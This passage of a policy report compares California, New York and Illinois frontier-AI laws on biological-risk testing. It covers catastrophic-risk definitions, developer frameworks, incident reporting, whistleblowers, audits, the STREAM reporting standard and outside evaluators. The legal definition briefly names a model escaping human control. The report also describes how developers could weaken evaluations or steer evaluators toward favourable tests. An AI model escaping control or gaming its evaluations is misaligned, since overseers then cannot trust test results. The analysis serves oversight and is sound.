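The laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

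"Expert-level assistance" seems broader than Anthropic's CB-2 because it does not require the model to replace an expert. Two biologists rated Mythos 5 at or above a knowledgeable specialist. Its help could therefore meet this part of the definition, even though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The state would still have to show a material risk of mass casualties or damage.

The definition excludes information that the public can find in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot dismiss its model's answers merely because an open-weight model gives the same ones, and new open releases do not raise the baseline as they do under the relative standard that OpenAI considered for gpt-oss. A developer could still argue that every fact its model supplied appears in some paper. The developer would be overlooking the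 value of gathering scattered facts and applying them to one person's failed experiment, but the statutes leave unclear whether the exclusion would apply.

### A plan that binds the developer that wrote it

A large developer's plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, must describe how it approaches ten subjects. Five of them matter most for biological tests:

- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
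- the safeguards it applies in response to the results
- how it reviews the results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the internal governance that ensures all this happens

The developer must then follow its plan. If the plan promises a test of a helpful-only model before each release and the developer skips the test, the attorney general can sue. Legislators do not have to choose the tests or rewrite the law whenever a benchmark saturates.

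A precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer that promises biological tests every three months breaks its plan if it misses one, but a violation is hard to prove if the developer promised only to test "when appropriate". New York requires a little more than California and Illinois because developers must describe their methods "in detail".

A developer can also change its plan, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 10 March that would have crossed the old threshold, and explain the change on 31 March. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect would prevent this.

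A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. These summaries can go in a system card. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may be useful for biology, because a company would risk a challenge if it cited a trial too small to detect a doubling in novices' performance as proof that its model doesn't help them.

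### Internal use, incidents and staff

The laws differ more in their reporting rules and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
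| Report if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Yes | None in the RAISE Act | Yes |
| Independent audit of compliance | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |

The figures for Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

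The internal-use rules cover models that a company never sells. The EU's Act may not apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, but a large developer in California must explain in its plan how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using such a model internally. This includes Google DeepMind, whose framework has no trigger for biological tests before internal use. The states keep the periodic summaries confidential, so the public cannot judge their quality. Developers must also summarize "any assessment", so they can report less by doing fewer assessments.

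Each state sends these summaries to an office with little obvious expertise in biology. California and Illinois use their emergency agencies, and New York is creating an office within its financial regulator. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, and those fees could pay for specialists.

The incident deadlines are short, but few biological cases would trigger them. Theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the EU Code requires a report within five days of the theft itself. Harm from a biological weapon counts once a catastrophic risk has materialised. The chikungunya research that Anthropic disclosed would probably not have qualified, because nobody had been harmed. Officials who relied on these reports would learn about most biological misuse too late to prevent it.

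Staff may be a better source of early warning. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, a group that should include the people who run biological tests. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

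SB 53 also requires large developers in California to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates and tell directors about the reports every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly presents the same arrangement in Illinois as going beyond California. California's new whistleblower protection applies to employees, so a consultant who red-teams a model for a few weeks probably cannot rely on it.

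The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so a developer that promised such a trial and skipped it could save more than California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million. A violation in the US would also bring bad publicity and legal costs, but the fines alone would not make a large developer delay a launch.

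### Auditors in Illinois and California

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on its plan and its reports. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require that this be done on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

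The report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given the senior staff in charge enough authority to do their job. This could reveal, for example, that executives routinely overrule a safety officer, which is unlikely to appear in a system card.

The auditor checks compliance, not how dangerous the model is. Suppose a plan promises that experts will judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the experts do so after an exercise with six teams. The auditor can confirm that they met and recorded their reasons. Even if six teams were too few to support the conclusion, the developer has followed its plan.

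A version of California's SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no audit requirement. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that prepare for audits without making them compulsory. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations to assess AI models, which the California State Senate says starts on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

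An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for assessments and more advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission could have defined an adequate biological test. The final California scheme may still help Illinois, where developers will need qualified auditors within about a year.

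### Federal law and voluntary guidance

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law requiring developers to test their models for biological risk. Jerry McNerney, the California state senator who sponsored SB 813, called Washington "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's risks. A future federal law could override the state laws, as SB 53 acknowledges. The states may also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of their own, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.

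The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, offers voluntary guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, which companies can't be fined for ignoring. Its second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for it, measure the risk and manage it before release. The draft includes specific advice on chemical and biological risks.

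State law could indirectly make some of this guidance binding. A large developer's plan must explain how it incorporates national standards and industry best practices. If the plan says the developer follows a particular recommendation in AI 800-1, the developer has to follow it, as with any other commitment in the plan.

### Whether outsiders can judge the tests

A summary that satisfies these laws may still give a biologist very little information. A developer could report that it tested a model on virology questions, found it below the threshold and had help from an outside firm. Readers would not know how many questions it used, whether the model refused any or what score would have caused concern.

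McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a weak test can get a good grade if the developer describes it fully. Its questions fall into six groups, and cases from earlier sections show why the answers matter:

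| Subject | Examples of what the report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out | The Gemini reports do not give the alert threshold for biology |
| Construction and marking | The number of questions, the scoring method and how far graders agreed | With 107 questions, VCT could not rank the leading open models |
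| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards and techniques | A limited computing budget may have lowered Mythos 5.1's RNA scores |
| Model's performance | The average, the uncertainty and the number of runs | Chance could explain a gap of several points on VCT |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how the testers got their best work | Anthropic's mark on VCT is 22.1 per cent and OpenAI's is 31 |
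| Interpretation | How long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreement | Anthropic did not disclose whether anyone disputed its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 |

McCaslin and colleagues give two examples of why such detail is necessary. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can interpret the scores only if OpenAI documents the change well. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a controlled trial, run by the company, of how much the model helped people with planning and acquiring biological weapons. Such a trial could be much better evidence than a question-and-answer test, but its value is limited if outsiders cannot examine the method.

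Some of the same researchers then used STREAM to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could improve by copying one another. All three were weak on elicitation and on examples of test material. The comparison covers reports from spring 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar one for the 2026 models. The newer system cards contain more exercises with people, which STREAM's main checklist does not cover.

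New York could require such detail. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could probably adopt a template like STREAM without new legislation.

### How much to publish

More disclosure lets other scientists find mistakes, repeat a test and improve it. It also helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years while patients kept taking it. In biology, however, a full account of a dangerous result could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it.

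The Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing the information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, broad methods, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, ways of enhancing the model |
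| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to act on it | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets |

The right tier for some information depends on the results. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but might withhold the name if the test exposed an unfixed weakness that attackers could exploit. It could disclose the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio likewise did not name the topic on which the models shared a weakness in BioTIER.

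The Forum also reports that some experts want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. This makes sense because such a claim helps justify releasing the model, and the details of a failed attempt are usually less useful to an attacker. A developer that has found a dangerous capability could publish the overall risk level and keep the rest private.

The tiers are weakest on elicitation. The Forum places the details of model enhancements in Tier 2, although it acknowledges that many experts would make them public. Readers need some of these details to interpret a low score. The Forum's members are AI companies, which also have commercial reasons to keep their techniques private. As a reasonable compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and the general kind of tools used, but not the exact methods.

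Under STREAM, a developer can have an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, check the sensitive details it keeps secret, and can include that party's statement in its report. The statement should specify what the reviewers saw and whether it supported the developer's conclusion, since a general assurance that someone reviewed the tests would add little.

### What outside evaluators need

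A statement about documents is reliable only if the developer ran the tests honestly and well. An outside evaluator can find out more by testing the model. The AI Evaluator Forum, which includes SecureBio, has written a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. SecureBio follows it and has added its own rules.

The evaluator needs a near-final version of the model, set up as customers will get it, to judge the safeguards, and a version without safeguards to check for dangerous abilities that refusals might hide. The state laws do not discourage this sharing, because giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it.

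The length of access to a model determines which tests an evaluator can run. A week was enough for SecureBio to run its benchmarks on GPT-5.5, and the EU Code's example of 20 business days would allow more expert work. SecureBio reports how long it had access to a model and how any shortage of time or resources affected its judgment.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on how it is funded. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applied. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it does not let developers control its research. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but evaluators still face pressure to keep a company's goodwill because they need it to get access to the next model.

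Freedom to publish is the best protection against that pressure. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It shows the developer its report in advance so that the developer can identify confidential business information, but the developer may not remove poor results. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is safe, it publishes its findings alongside the developer's report so that the developer cannot quote them out of context.

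An evaluator must also protect its questions from the companies it tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it shares, which would suggest that the shared tasks had leaked. It gives developers overall scores without the answers, so they cannot train a model to pass particular questions. An auditor who wants to compare two models question by question may therefore have to get the data from SecureBio rather than the developer.

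### Self-testing and outside testing

A developer testing its own model has advantages that an outsider who gets the model two weeks before launch cannot match. It can start during training, use much more computing power and retrain copies of the model. It also knows what has changed since the last version. Keeping the work inside the company limits the number of people who see dangerous results.

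But the developer also profits from a favourable result. Without falsifying anything, it can stop trying to elicit the model's capabilities once the score is comfortably low, choose an easy baseline or describe an ambiguous finding generously. An outside evaluator has less reason to do this and can apply the same test to many companies' models, as SecureBio did with 52 models in BioTIER. Only a few outside groups can do this work, though, so a flaw in one group's tests could affect the assessment of every major model.

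Internal and outside testing work best together, with the developer running the full set of tests and an outsider repeating some of them. Suppose a developer runs 20 biological tests, and two have faults that a careful repeat would expose. An outsider who repeats five tests chosen at random has a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one fault, and one who repeats ten has a 76 per cent chance. Repeating tests would not reveal a capability that none of the 20 measures, so the outsider also needs time to run its own tests.

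None of the three state laws requires an outside evaluator to repeat a developer's tests. California and New York require a developer only to describe how it uses third parties and to report the extent of their involvement, and the annual audit in Illinois covers compliance. A developer can therefore limit an evaluator to the tests on which its model looks safest. To prevent this, the evaluator should choose which tests to repeat, and should announce its choice only after the developer has handed over all its results.
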